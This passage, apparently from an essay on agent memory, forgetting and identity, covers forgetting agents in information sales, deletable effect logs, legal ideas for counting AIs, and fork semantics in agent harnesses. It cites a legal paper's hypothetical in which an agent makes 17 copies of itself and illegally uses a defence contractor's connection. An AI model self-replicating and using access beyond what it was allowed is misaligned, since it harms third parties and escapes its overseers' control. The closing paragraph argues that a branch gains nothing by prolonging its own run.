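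Forgetting can also make an agent a better trading partner. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's paradox about selling information. A buyer wants to inspect a report before paying for it, but has no reason to pay after reading it. Suppose that half of all such reports are worth $100 to the buyer and the rest are worth nothing. Without inspecting a report, the buyer should pay at most $50 for it, so a seller who wants at least $70 for a good report cannot sell it. The sale could go ahead if the buyer were an agent that could inspect the report and reliably forget it after declining to buy.

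The seller needs proof that the agent will forget. Schlegel and Sun suggest running the agent in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The program would delete the report if the buyer declined. The guarantee is imperfect because researchers have found ways to extract secrets from such environments, for instance by measuring how long operations take.

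In Schlegel and Sun's formal model, forgetting is like taking a pill that the player remembers taking. The buyer's agent would therefore know that it had inspected a report, but not what the report contained. If it forgot the inspection too, it might keep asking to see the same report. A designer can avoid this by leaving a short note that the agent inspected the report and declined it. The note does reveal something, because an agent that declined probably did not think the report was worth the price.

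Effect logs can conflict with deliberate forgetting. Ding and colleagues observe that an operator cannot fulfil a request to delete personal data if nobody can alter the log that holds it. Deleting the original entry is not enough if copies survive in summaries or search indexes. But a log can prevent duplicate invoices without containing customer details, so the operator can keep those details in a separate store that allows deletion.

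### Which runs form one agent

When a harness copies or replaces an agent, the agent may have to decide whose interests to serve, even if it has complete records. It could act for its own branch, for every run with the same weights, or for the person who gave it the task.

Conitzer treats the boundary between agents as a choice for designers, who can draw it differently for different purposes. Self-driving cars could share all their data while each puts its own passengers first, or keep their data separate while making decisions for everyone's benefit. He cites evidence that people would be reluctant to buy a car that did not put its occupants first. If so, cars that do so might save more lives overall because more people would use the safer technology.

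Whether forked sessions should share a log depends on whether they act for the same client. Suppose a harness forks a session after general research on house prices, then assigns one branch to a buyer and the other to the seller. The branches share a past, but each should now act for its own client and keep that client's information private. Two attempts at processing the same invoice have the same client, so they should share a log.

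Arbel, Goldstein and Salib approach the question from law in *How to Count AIs*. In their opening example, an agent makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and the resulting network illegally uses a defence contractor's connection. It is unclear whether the original and its copies are one agent or 18, and some of the other systems involved no longer exist by the time anyone investigates.

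They distinguish two tasks for the law. *Thin identity* connects each action to a responsible human. *Thick identity* sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties and rewards can influence the right ones. An effect log with branch identifiers would help with thin identity if it also recorded who launched each run, but it would not establish thick identity, because the identifiers don't show whether two branches share a goal or work against each other. If the branch that caused the harm no longer exists, fining another branch can deter such harm only if the branches care about the same money.

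Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity called an *A-corp*, which humans would own and AI systems would run. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate. The researchers expect systems to share control only with others that have the same goals, because control brings access to the A-corp's property, but nobody has tested this prediction yet. An operator with one retried invoice job can simply specify which runs serve which client.

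In L3M, an agent is a name together with the records stored under it, so a run that starts after a crash belongs to the same agent. A fork creates a new agent with the old transcript and no wider permissions than its source. Rewinding an agent keeps its name and adds a note to its log, but removes the later turns from what the model sees. Several agents can start from one *persona*, a set of instructions and lasting memories. A person can merge improvements from one agent's copy back into the shared version.

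*Conversations with Claude* reproduces a passage on memory and continuity from *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which contains guidelines Anthropic uses to train its models. Anthropic wants Claude to consider what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its experience matches a human's. Some human concepts may apply in a different form, and others may not apply at all. The passage gives no guidance on which session Claude should favour when several run in parallel.

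For ordinary work, the client's interests are a better basis for that choice than the agent's own survival. A duplicate payment costs the client the same amount whether the runs count as one agent or two, and the client benefits from a finished task whichever branch completes it. A branch that expects deletion therefore has no reason to prolong its own run. It should save any useful results where the other runs can find them and release any task it has claimed but not started.
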